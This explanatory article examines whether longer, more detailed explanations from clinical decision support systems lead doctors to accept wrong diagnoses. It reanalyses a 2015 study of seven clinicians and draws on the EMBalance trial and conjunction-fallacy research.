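# Fuller explanations and overreliance on AI decision support

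## What counts as a fuller explanation, and how reliance is measured

A decision support system is software that suggests a diagnosis, forecast or choice, which a person then accepts or rejects. Clinicians use such systems for screening, diagnosis and choosing drugs. Many systems display an explanation next to the suggestion, which designers hope will help people catch the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether explanations do that, and what changes when an explanation gets longer or more detailed.

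In one case, a 22-year-old student sees a doctor after some recent falls. She has ringing in her ears, has been vomiting, and drinks 65 units of alcohol a week. She takes small steps in a gait test, but three other balance tests are normal. The doctor enters these details into a support system, which suggests vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve that serves hearing and balance, with 81% confidence. The system also lists the facts behind the diagnosis, covering her history, her symptoms and all four test results. The diagnosis is wrong, although every item on the list is true of the patient.

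Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) invented this patient, seven other cases and the system's answers for a small study of clinicians, *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*. Some clinicians saw the full list and others saw only the test results. Their decisions suggested a trade-off: the full list seemed to lead clinicians to accept wrong diagnoses, while the short list seemed to lead them to reject some right ones.

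The student's screen shows two kinds of explanation. Bussone and colleagues call the list of facts a Why explanation, which gives the reasons for the suggestion. The 81% is a Confidence explanation, the system's stated probability that the suggestion is correct. The doctor can compare a list of reasons with the patient in front of her. The percentage is harder to use because she would need to know how often the system is right when it displays 81%, and she cannot learn that from a single case. Here, a "fuller explanation" means a Why explanation that states more of the facts, reasons or steps behind a suggestion.

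### Longer, wider or more relevant

An explanation can become fuller in different ways, and experimenters do not all vary the same one. The student's list could use more words, for example by replacing the word "tinnitus" with a paragraph on what it is. The doctor would read for longer and learn nothing more about the patient. The list could also cover more of the evidence, as when Bussone and colleagues added history and symptoms to the test results. Or it could offer more relevant evidence, meaning facts that change how likely a tumour is compared with the other things that make a young woman fall over.

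An explanation can easily have high coverage but low relevance. The three normal tests in the student's case all look for positional vertigo, a dizziness that sets in when the head moves. Normal results make positional vertigo less likely, but they don't particularly point to a tumour. Her drinking might explain the falls and vomiting without a tumour, so it arguably counts against the suggestion, yet it is listed as a fact in favour.

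*Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (2025), a paper on AI systems that predict disease, includes a rubric for scoring explanations. To score 7 to 10 points, the top band, an explanation must give the key facts for the prediction and the relevant facts against it, and briefly discuss why the opposing facts do not change the conclusion. An explanation with only supporting facts gets 1 to 3 points, with no extra credit for listing more of them. The reason given is that one-sided lists encourage snap judgement. This is a sensible standard for writing explanations, but the rubric does not show that doctors make better decisions when explanations meet it.

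### Completeness and soundness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from formal logic to describe explanations. *Completeness* is the extent to which an explanation describes all of the underlying system ("the whole truth"). *Soundness* is the extent to which each part of the explanation is truthful about that system ("nothing but the truth"). If a system uses fifteen data points and its explanation lists only five, the explanation is less complete. If the system uses a hundred decision trees and the explanation shows one simple rule in their place, the explanation is less sound.

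Both definitions concern the system rather than the patient, so a sound and complete explanation can still accompany a wrong diagnosis if it faithfully describes bad reasoning. Completeness in the strict sense does not apply to the student's case, because no program did any reasoning and the long list covered her medical record, not a computation. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of interpretable machine learning, uses the term differently. It defines completeness as describing a system's operation accurately, and counts an explanation as more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. That definition includes soundness in completeness, so it can't be used to study whether people can tell the two apart.

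Kulesza and colleagues made an early argument for explaining more, based on a study of a music recommender. They built the recommender from the listening records of about 200,000 users of Last.fm, an online music service. For each participant, the program found 15 listeners with similar taste, took artists from their collections, and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs with paper sheets that explained the choices. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had picked it.

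The researchers varied how complete and how sound the sheets were. To change completeness, they showed 5, 10 or all 15 of the similar listeners, and included or left out the program's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process. To change soundness, they showed a sample of the real decision trees, one tree that approximated them, or a crude tree that based the whole choice on a single feature such as danceability. Four groups got different combinations: high on both, medium on both, sound but incomplete, and complete but unsound.

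They wrongly expected the medium sheets to work best. They scored understanding by subtracting each person's incorrect statements about the program from the correct ones and putting the result on a scale from 0 to 10. People whose sheets were high in both soundness and completeness took three of the top four scores, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The two groups with highly complete sheets named more song features that the program used (5.5 per person against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it did not (4.6 against 6.3). These two groups also thought the explanations were more worth the effort. Not every addition helped, as only two people mentioned the program's certainty, once each. A later rule of thumb, repeated in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science findings, is that explanations should be sound and complete but not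 overwhelming.

This does not carry over very far to the doctor. Each group had only four or five people, and the researchers called the study qualitative. They measured how well participants understood a program, not whether they accepted bad recommendations, and a song is not wrong in the way that a diagnosis is. A person might understand a system better and still follow its bad advice, or understand it poorly and overrule it at the right moments.

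The results on trust are more suggestive. Participants with sound and complete sheets mostly trusted their explanations, and rightly. Those with complete but unsound sheets gave the three lowest trust ratings, so greater coverage did not earn trust when the explanations were obviously crude (one participant could not understand why the sheets kept coming back to loudness). But when the researchers asked separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, the two answers differed by only 1.5 points on average, on a 21-point scale. People could sense that something was wrong without being able to say what. In this study the confusion was fairly harmless, since poor soundness lowered the ratings for completeness too. The worry about the student's doctor is that the reverse will happen, and an explanation that visibly covers more will seem more accurate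 to her even though she cannot check its accuracy.

### Trust, reliance and two error rates

Such ratings measure trust, a person's stated belief that a system is reliable, while reliance is what the person does with its advice. The two can differ, since a doctor may distrust a system but follow it because she has no other help, or trust it but overrule it in a particular case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude from recent evidence that trust measures do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately. This is a reason to give more weight to decisions than to questionnaires.

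Reliance is *appropriate* when people accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. Their rate of agreement with the system doesn't measure this, because it counts both good and bad acceptances, as well as cases where the person would have given the same answer unaided. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept only 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. These studies had no common metric, but most had people decide in steps, typically answering once before seeing the advice and again afterward, so that the researchers could see whether the advice had changed people's answers.

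Errors run in both directions. CNIL's *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority, describes no uniform human reaction to algorithms in the literature, but a tendency to accept their output and an opposite tendency to reject it, each with its own mistakes. So reliance needs two numbers:

- The **overreliance rate**, *o*, is the number of wrong suggestions accepted divided by the number of all wrong suggestions.
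- The **self-reliance rate**, *u*, is the number of right suggestions rejected divided by the number of all right suggestions. Researchers also call this problem under-reliance.

A doctor can get a perfect score on either rate without exercising any judgement. Accepting every suggestion gives a *u* of zero but an *o* of 100%, and rejecting every suggestion gives the opposite. A simple measure of judgement is how often a person accepts right suggestions minus how often she accepts wrong ones, or 1 − *u* − *o*, which is zero in both cases.

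Suppose a system advises a doctor on 100 cases and is right in 80. A decision counts as correct when the doctor accepts a right suggestion or rejects a wrong one. The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation shown | Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | *u* | *o* | 1 − *u* − *o* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 10 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 70 |
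| Fuller, merely more persuasive | 72 | 13 | 10% | 65% | 25% | 79 |
| Fuller, helps to tell right from wrong | 68 | 9 | 15% | 45% | 40% | 79 |

The merely persuasive explanation raises the doctor's acceptance of both right and wrong suggestions by 15 percentage points. Self-reliance falls from 25% to 10%, and overreliance rises from 50% to 65%. She is no better at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions stays at 25 points. Yet she makes nine more correct decisions than before, the same increase as with the explanation that does help her tell good advice from bad.

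She gains only because the system is usually right. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, and acceptance of every kind of suggestion rises by an amount *d*, the share of correct decisions changes by *d*(2*p* − 1). In the table that is 0.15 × 0.6, or nine points. If the system had been right in only 40 of the 100 cases, the doctor would have made three fewer correct decisions with the same explanation. If half the suggestions had been wrong, as in the set of eight cases that includes the 22-year-old student, the number of correct decisions would not have changed. An experiment that reports only final accuracy, with a system that is usually right, will therefore make any persuasive explanation look better than it is.

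Where people see the advice from the start, *o* includes errors they would have made without it, so comparing *o* between explanations is more informative than looking at a single value. Both rates also count all mistakes equally, although missing a tumour is very different from ordering an unnecessary scan.

### Is "completeness bias" an established term?

"Completeness bias" is used here for the tendency to find an explanation more convincing because it says more, whether or not the addition bears on its truth. The term is a convenient label, not the name of a recognised bias. *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic review of 37 papers from a corpus of 285 (XAI is short for explainable AI). Its abstract lists four ways in which biases and explanations affect each other, including that explanations can make a bias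 worse, but does not use the term "completeness bias". Brand (2023), in a summary under the same title, reports that the review identifies 53 biases and gives automation bias, over-generalization and homunculus bias as examples, but does not mention completeness bias either.

Brand adds that the reviewers often prefer the term "explanatory heuristics", because a habit of thought need not lead to error. The term fits here, because a system that can list the relevant facts of a case has at least shown that it has them, and a doctor is not foolish to give it some credit for that.

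Psychologists use a related term, "explanatory completeness". Korman and Khemlani, in *Explanatory Completeness*, start from the finding that people prefer complete explanations. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that seem to conflict with this, in which people preferred an explanation with one clause to one with several, even when the longer one was more probable. The two preferences may be compatible. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier literature, lists the hypothesis that people welcome several causes when these form a simple chain, so a complete explanation that follows a single chain might satisfy both preferences. Still, more detail may not always persuade people.

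Completeness bias also differs from automation bias, the readiness to follow a machine's advice because it comes from a machine, which can occur without any explanation. To demonstrate completeness bias, an experimenter has to hold the suggestion fixed, add material that has no bearing on whether the suggestion is right, and find that people believe the suggestion more. If the added material is relevant, a rise in acceptance may be reasonable.

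## The 2015 study of seven clinicians

Bussone and colleagues came close to running an experiment of this kind. The clinicians in their study judged suggestions from the same set of eight diagnoses, but some saw a longer list of facts about the patient next to each suggestion. The clinicians had typed all of these facts into the software themselves, so the longer list gave them no new information about the patient and could only change what they thought of the system.

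The study was part of EMBalance, a European project to build a decision support system for balance disorders. Dizziness can come from the inner ear, a migraine or a stroke, and the average patient needs 4.5 visits to get a correct diagnosis and a suitable treatment plan, according to Bamiou, Kikidis and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic accuracy and usability of the EMBalance decision support system*, a trial of the working system with real patients. According to the trial's protocol, *EMBalance*, the system was meant to help doctors reach a definitive diagnosis and manage the condition. The general practitioners who see dizzy patients first are rarely specialists, so a typical user would have little knowledge of her own to check the system's suggestions against.

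### Eight patients and a pretend system

The participants had 6.5 years of experience on average. All had trained in general medicine, and none had special knowledge of balance disorders. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the researchers described eight invented patients on slips of paper, one fact per slip, and handed them over gradually, as in a consultation. For each patient, the participant entered the history, symptoms and four test results into the software, read the suggested diagnosis, and accepted or rejected it, thinking aloud throughout.

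The researchers supplied their ready-made answers by the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person behind the scenes plays the part of the machine. Half of the system's suggestions were wrong. The researchers told participants that the system had a database and that its suggestions might not always be correct.

| Patient | Some of the findings | Suggested diagnosis | Confidence | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
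| Man, 30 | Ringing in left ear, vertigo on standing up quickly, positive head-hang test | Vestibular neuritis | 24% | Wrong |
| Woman, 42 | Recent falls, vertigo linked to diet, motion intolerance in two eye tests | Vestibular migraine | 26% | Right |
| Man, 82 | Recent falls, hearing loss, small steps in gait test | Age-related imbalance | 28% | Wrong |
| Man, 51 | Recent falls, vertigo on sitting up, one positive test for positional vertigo | Positional vertigo (anterior canal) | 78% | Right |
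| Woman, 64 | Fluctuating hearing loss, ringing in both ears, four normal tests | Ménière's disease | 19% | Right |
| Woman, 43 | Vertigo on rolling over in bed, abnormal eye movements in one test | Positional vertigo (horizontal canal) | 84% | Right |
| Woman, 22 | Recent falls, vomiting, 65 units of alcohol a week | Vestibular schwannoma | 81% | Wrong |
| Man, 58 | Vertigo on rolling over in bed, abnormal eye movements in three tests | Vertebrobasilar ischaemia (poor blood supply to the back of the brain) | 77% | Wrong |

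The wrong diagnoses were not easy to spot, because each shared some symptoms or test results with the right one. For example, the 58-year-old man and the 43-year-old woman both get vertigo when they roll over in bed. The system correctly attributed her vertigo to the position of her head, but for him it suggested something close to a stroke.

The researchers called the version of the software with the full list *Comprehensive* and the one with only the test results *Selective*. Four participants used *Comprehensive* and three used *Selective*, and the researchers balanced the groups by how much participants said they knew about balance disorders. No one tried both versions, because the researchers feared this would make the software seem unpredictable.

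Leaving out the history and symptoms weakened some explanations more than others. The diagnosis of Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear, in the 64-year-old woman rests on her hearing loss, ringing in the ears and spontaneous attacks of vertigo. The Selective screen showed none of these and gave four normal test results as the grounds for the diagnosis, so a doctor would have had some reason to reject the suggestion.

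### What the clinicians decided

The participants judged 52 suggestions in total and accepted 39. Bussone and colleagues published each person's decisions, so readers can calculate both error rates, overreliance (wrong suggestions accepted) and self-reliance (right suggestions rejected).

| Clinician | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
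| C01 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| C02 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 8 |
| C03 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| C04 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| **All Comprehensive** | **11 of 15 (73%)** | **1 of 13 (8%)** | **16 of 28 (57%)** |
| S01 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| S02 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| S03 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| **All Selective** | **7 of 12 (58%)** | **3 of 12 (25%)** | **14 of 24 (58%)** |

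The two groups made correct decisions about equally often, but they made different mistakes. The Comprehensive group made 12 errors, 11 of them by accepting a wrong diagnosis. The Selective group made 10 errors, 3 of them by rejecting a correct diagnosis. This difference is the basis for the paper's claim that fuller explanations led to overreliance and briefer ones to self-reliance.

Neither list seems to have helped people tell good suggestions from bad. The Comprehensive group accepted 92% of right suggestions and 73% of wrong ones, a gap of 19 percentage points, compared with 17 points in the Selective group. People given the longer list accepted more suggestions of both kinds, much like the pattern for the "merely more persuasive" explanation in the invented table above.

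The paper's text has two inconsistencies. It describes seven primary care practitioners and one nurse practitioner, eight in total, but then gives the sample as five men and two women, and its table has seven rows. It also reports that both groups decided wrongly in over half of the instances, but the table shows 22 wrong decisions out of 52, or 42%.

The confidence figures had less effect than the lists. Participants accepted 21 of the 26 suggestions that came with a high percentage and 18 of the 26 that came with a low one. Only one person, C04, mentioned the system's certainty as a reason to trust it. The researchers found this surprising, since design guidelines recommend showing confidence. But two of the four high-confidence suggestions were wrong, and so were two of the four low-confidence ones, so the percentages were no help in telling right suggestions from wrong ones, though the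 clinicians had no way of knowing that.

### Why the long list persuaded people and the short one did not

Participants rated their trust in the system before and after using it, on a scale from 1 ("distrust completely") to 7 ("trust completely"). Trust rose for three of the four participants who used the Comprehensive version and one of the three who used the Selective version.

Some took the list as evidence of medical knowledge. C04 called it "proof that the system is matching the information with digital medical knowledge", and supposed that an algorithm with the latest research was behind it. Others thought the system had picked out the features that matter most in a diagnosis, although the Comprehensive version listed everything. C03 found the system's decision-making similar to doctors', which also inspired trust.

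All three impressions were false. There was no algorithm, no research and no reasoning, and the participants had supplied the facts on the list. With a real system the same inferences would be more reasonable, but they would still be about how the system works in general, and the doctor could not tell from them whether it was right about this patient.

Some participants gave up their own view when they read the software's suggestion. C02 said, "I guess this thing knows more than me," before accepting. C04 would never have thought of one of the diagnoses, but reconsidered because the software proposed it. It is hard to say how much the list contributed. Both remarks are about the software knowing better, which is closer to automation bias than to completeness bias, and neither refers to the facts on the screen.

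Clinicians in the Selective group noticed that the explanations left out information. S03, who relies more on the patient's history and story, said, "It only says exams, so it does lower my confidence." S02 concluded that the system did not take clinical details into account and so did not think like a doctor. These clinicians assumed that the system had ignored whatever it did not display, even though they had just entered the history and symptoms themselves. Their assumption was fair, because the list was presented as the grounds for the diagnosis.

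The individual decisions fit the trade-off less neatly than these comments do. C01, who had the long list, said "it just tells me what I know already" and rejected three of the four wrong diagnoses. S01, who had the short list, accepted all eight suggestions, including the tumour in the 22-year-old student. S01 had a useful doubt about that tumour, which tends to cause ringing on one side only, and wished the screen had shown this. The student's record did not specify which ear was ringing.

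### What the clinicians wanted to know

Bussone and colleagues also asked what would help people judge the system's reliability. Participants wanted four kinds of information, rather than just longer lists, and most of it was missing from both versions of the software.

The clinicians wanted to know what the certainty percentage meant and where it came from. Four misunderstood it or were unsure, and S03 asked whether a certainty of 19% meant a 19% chance that the diagnosis was correct. A low figure was especially puzzling when the system offered no other diagnosis, and C02 wondered why the certainty was so low if there was only one candidate. The researchers concluded that a system should define the number, explain on request how it was calculated, and show the figures for the alternatives.

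Four participants asked for a description of the suggested disease, such as its risk factors, its usual symptoms or a typical patient. This would have given them something to compare the patient with. A list of the patient's own symptoms is of limited use to a doctor who does not remember what Ménière's disease looks like.

Four participants wanted deeper explanations. C01 asked for the physical link between a test result and the disorder, for example how a certain eye movement points to a problem in the ear canal. Three participants wanted to see how much each finding counted toward the decision. S02 also wanted to see the signs against the diagnosis, because "in medicine it's not just the positives, it's the negatives". The software showed only facts that supposedly supported its suggestion.

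Participants also asked for a differential diagnosis, a set of rival diagnoses that a doctor tries to rule out. They did so for a quarter of the suggestions, often when they were unsure. C01 explained the need: "Lots of things match lots of disease profiles."

The requests for opposing signs and rival diagnoses look the most promising, because they would add information that could count against a wrong suggestion. But the study did not test any of the four, so it doesn't show whether they would help clinicians make better decisions. C01 said that an explanation of what the positive findings meant would make them "more willing to accept" a diagnosis, which could be good or bad depending on whether the diagnosis is right. The researchers warned that a closer view of the reasoning might also lead users to over-rely on it.

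### How far the counts support the claim

The researchers ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small, and they called their findings preliminary. They still concluded that Comprehensive explanations "promoted over-reliance" and Selective ones "promoted self-reliance", though the counts are too small to establish either claim.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables of counts, gives *p* = 0.45 for the difference in overreliance and *p* = 0.32 for the difference in self-reliance. If the choice of version had no effect, chance alone would produce results at least as unusual as these about 45% and 32% of the time, respectively. Overreliance differed by 15 percentage points, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 points in the opposite direction to about 50 points in the expected one.

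Even this overstates the evidence, because the test treats all 52 decisions as independent. They came from seven people, and someone who accepts one doubtful diagnosis is likely to accept the next. If we compare people instead of decisions, there are only 35 ways to divide them into a group of four and a group of three. A two-sided rank test therefore cannot give a *p*-value below 2/35, or about 0.06, which misses the usual 5% threshold however large the effect of the explanations.

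Small changes in who took part, or in which version they used, would also change the result. C03 completed only four of the eight cases, and the suggested diagnosis was wrong in three of those. Without C03, each group judged 12 wrong suggestions, and the Comprehensive group accepted eight while the Selective group accepted seven, a difference of one decision. C04 accepted every suggestion. If C04 had done the same with the Selective version, the Selective group would have accepted 69% of wrong suggestions and the Comprehensive group 64%, and the study might have reported the opposite.

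A study would need about 150 wrong suggestions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference from these rates. If each clinician judged four wrong suggestions, that would take nearly 40 clinicians per group, and more if decisions by the same person tend to go the same way. The researchers point out that recruiting doctors is difficult. A small study that records what doctors say as they decide is still useful, though more for suggesting explanations for a pattern than for showing that the pattern exists.

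The two versions also differed in both length and coverage. The Comprehensive list was longer, and it included kinds of evidence that the Selective list left out. S03 and S02 complained about the missing history, not about brevity, and a list of forty test results might have put them off just as much. To separate the effects of length and coverage, the researchers would have needed a third version, such as a one-line summary of the history, symptoms and tests, or a Selective list padded to the length of the Comprehensive one.

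The study lacks two other comparisons. Participants did not record a diagnosis before they saw the system's suggestion, so some of the 18 wrong acceptances may be mistakes they would have made alone. No one used the software without an explanation, yet Bussone and colleagues argue that providing none is not viable because users would then rely too much on themselves. They extrapolate from the long and short lists, but showing no list might work differently from showing a short one. S03 lost confidence after seeing that the system listed only examinations, and would not have got that impression without a list.

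A newer experiment included people without explanations and found effects in the same direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time when it came with a written explanation and 69.9% of the time when it did not. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without. The first difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.007), but the second easily could be (*p* = 0.515), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The experiment therefore gives good support only for the useful side of the trade-off, that explanations reduce the rejection of right advice. Because it compared some explanation with none, it does not show what a longer explanation would do.

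*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws on earlier experiments to conclude, more broadly, that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The gaps of 19 and 17 points in the 2015 study are what one would expect if this is true, but with so few decisions they could fit many other conclusions too.

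### When a fuller explanation would be worth it

If the trade-off is real, a hospital choosing between the two versions would have to weigh one kind of mistake against the other. The right choice would depend on how often the system is right and how bad each kind of mistake is.

Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right. Let rejecting a right suggestion cost one unit of harm, and accepting a wrong one cost *k* units. With *u* as the self-reliance rate and *o* as the overreliance rate, the average harm per case is:

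p × u + k × (1 − p) × o

The first part is the harm from rejecting right suggestions, and the second is the harm from accepting wrong ones. Working this out for both explanations and comparing them shows that the fuller explanation does less harm when:

p(u_brief − u_full) > k(1 − p)(o_full − o_brief)

On the left is what the fuller explanation gains, because people reject fewer right suggestions. On the right is what it loses, because they accept more wrong ones. The two sides are equal at a break-even accuracy of:

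p = k(o_full − o_brief) / ((u_brief − u_full) + k(o_full − o_brief))

In the 2015 counts, self-reliance was 17.3 points lower with the Comprehensive version (7.7% against 25%), and overreliance was 15 points higher (73.3% against 58.3%). If both mistakes are equally bad, the fuller explanation is better for any system that is right more than about 46% of the time, which is 0.15 / (0.173 + 0.15). If accepting a wrong diagnosis is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the system has to be right more than 81% of the time.

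| Harm from accepting a wrong suggestion, relative to rejecting a right one (*k*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 15% |
| Equal | 46% |
| Twice | 63% |
| Five times | 81% |
| Ten times | 90% |

The Comprehensive group made the correct decision 57% of the time, against 58% for the other group. It did slightly worse because C03's unfinished session left it with 15 wrong suggestions and only 13 right ones. The system in the study was otherwise right half the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, the same rates of correct decisions on each would have given the Comprehensive group 59.5%, so it should have done slightly better if both kinds of error count equally.

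These percentages are not a sound basis for designing anything. They come from differences that might well be due to chance, and leaving out C03 lowers the break-even accuracy from 46% to 33% with equal costs, and from 81% to 71% at five times the cost. The formula also assumes that people's error rates stay the same when the system's accuracy changes. But a doctor who uses a system for months may notice that it is often wrong and start rejecting more of its advice, or find that it is usually right and stop checking. Both rates would then change with *p* and need to be measured again at each level of accuracy. The formula is still useful for seeing which facts matter, and why the same explanation might help in one clinic and do harm in another.

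The trial by Bamiou and colleagues provides a real accuracy figure for this calculation. Primary care doctors in Britain, Germany, Greece and Belgium saw 194 patients with dizziness, 100 of them with the EMBalance system and 94 without. Specialists who did not know which doctors had used the system then examined every patient. The system's first choice matched the specialist's diagnosis in 42% of cases, just below the break-even accuracy when both kinds of error are equally bad. Its second choice was right in another 21%, so its accuracy was 63% if either choice counts. At 63%, the fuller explanation is better if both errors are equally bad and makes little difference if a wrong acceptance is twice as bad. Both figures are well below the 81% needed if a wrong acceptance is five times as bad.

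The doctors who used the system reached the right diagnosis in 54% of cases, against 41.5% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their 54% was also below the system's own 63%. In at least nine of the 100 cases, one of the system's top two choices was right and the doctor's diagnosis was still wrong. Bamiou and colleagues suggest that doctors did not always adopt the suggestions, and that unfamiliar specialist language may have been part of the reason. The trial did not compare explanations, so it cannot show whether a fuller one would have corrected those diagnoses. It does show that rejecting good advice is a problem in this field, alongside the danger of accepting bad advice.

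The relative harm of the two errors also depends on the disease. The EMBalance system often suggested a lesion in the brainstem or cerebellum, which can be life-threatening, but specialists agreed in only 6 of 41 cases, or 15%. A doctor who wrongly accepts that suggestion may order an unnecessary scan, while one who wrongly rejects it may send a stroke patient home. If missing the lesion is five times as bad as ordering the unnecessary scan, *k* is one fifth and the break-even accuracy is also 15%. At the 2015 rates, the fuller explanation would then be about as good as the brief one for that diagnosis, even though most of the suggestions were wrong.

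## Psychology experiments on complete, detailed and irrelevant explanations

Seven clinicians are too few to show whether a longer explanation persuades people. Psychologists have studied the question with much larger samples, usually without a computer system, by asking people how probable a claim is or how good an explanation seems. They add material to the claim or explanation, ranging from a plausible cause to a made-up word, which makes it easier to see what people are responding to.

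### Why added detail can make a claim seem likelier

A system might suggest that a patient has Ménière's disease and add that stress set off her latest attack. Adding the trigger makes a better story, but the diagnosis and trigger together are less likely to be true than the diagnosis alone. If 30 of 100 patients like her have Ménière's disease, and stress set off the latest attack in 12 of those 30, the diagnosis is right for 30% of the patients, while the diagnosis and trigger are both right for only 12%.

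This follows from the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The rule holds because A is true in every case where A and B are both true. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where the last factor cannot be more than 1. Each further detail multiplies the probability by another such factor. Three details that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, cut the probability of the whole claim roughly in half.

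The rule applies to details that someone asserts. Evidence can still make a diagnosis more probable. If a doctor learns that her patient's hearing comes and goes, Ménière's disease may well become more probable. But when the system repeats facts that the doctor already knows, like those in the 2015 study, the probability of the diagnosis should not change.

People often judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which breaks the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. The best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. When 142 students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank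 teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Doctors made the same mistake in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short descriptions of patients and asked them to rank six possible findings from most to least likely. One patient was a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung after gallbladder surgery. The list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual with such a clot, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the pair of symptoms above the unusual symptom alone, and the lowest figure for any problem was 73%.

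A separate group of 32 physicians ranked the same lists by how typical each item was of the patient's condition. Their rankings correlated above 0.95 with the probability rankings on every problem. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge probability by *representativeness*, which is how well something fits their picture of the case. Shortness of breath fits the picture of a lung clot, so it makes the odd symptom listed with it seem more plausible.

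Later studies found that doctors also make this error. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* counts three published studies in which physicians or medical students did so. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, 68.6% of residents made the error on a clinical problem, somewhat fewer than the 80–90% usually found with the Linda problem.

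A detail can also persuade by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, Mr. G., the error rate fell to 29%. The added detail was equally likely to be true in both versions, but only Mr. F.'s age helped explain his heart attack.

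Adding a motive also made a claim seem more likely to students. They read about John P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked what a police investigation might find. Of those who saw the statement that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the statement that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a lawyer who guesses at a motive may make a case more persuasive but less probable. Their evidence comes from students' rankings rather than jury verdicts.

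Professional forecasters at a 1982 congress were no more careful. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

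### Is it really a mistake?

Critics have proposed many interpretations under which these answers are not errors, and *From is to ought, and back* lists several. People may take "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis without shortness of breath. They may read "and" as "or", or estimate how likely one symptom is if the other is present. They may also use "probable" more loosely than mathematicians do.

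Tversky and Kahneman anticipated some of this. They asked 62 of the physicians whether they had assumed that a symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no. *Conjunction Fallacy* also notes that the forecasters who judged the suspension alone could not have read it as "suspension without an invasion", because they never saw the invasion mentioned. When 24 other physicians discussed their errors on the questionnaire, they did not defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

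The comparison between separate groups can be read more charitably, however. Forecasters who had not thought of an invasion might have set the chance of a suspension too low, and the longer scenario would then have reminded them of a real way it could happen. An explanation can help a doctor in the same way if it mentions a cause she has overlooked. This reading does not apply to the internists, who saw both options and still ranked the narrower one higher.

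The question's wording also makes a large difference. In another version of the heart attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in the survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

| How the students gave their estimates | Students | Gave the narrower group the higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| As percentages | 147 | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 159 | 31% |
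| As a number of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| As a number out of 100, after estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Counting men seems to help people notice that one group is part of the other. The error was harder to remove in the Linda problem, where 57% of students rated the feminist bank teller as more likely even when the plain option became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so we can't infer from a figure like 91% how often doctors reason this way at work.

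### What makes an explanation seem complete

People feel that some explanations are complete, even though one can always ask for the cause of each cause. Korman and Khemlani's *How people detect incomplete explanations* suggests that this feeling depends on whether people can fit the explanation into a single mental picture of what happened. A chain in which A causes B and B causes C fits into one picture, while two separate causes of the same event, or two separate effects of the same cause, require two.

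The experiments used invented topics so that participants could not draw on prior knowledge. Participants played a teacher marking students' explanations of, for example, why a factory machine called a Zindo narrows an aperture. They rated each one from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

In the first experiment, with 51 people, two-step chains scored 3.56, against 3.02 for two causes of one effect and 2.84 for two effects of one cause. The second, with 50 people, produced the same ranking, with scores of 3.26, 2.83 and 2.64. The first experiment also included one-step chains, which were expected to seem complete but scored just 2.71. With those included, chains did not score reliably higher than the other explanations, and the researchers left one-step chains out of the second experiment.

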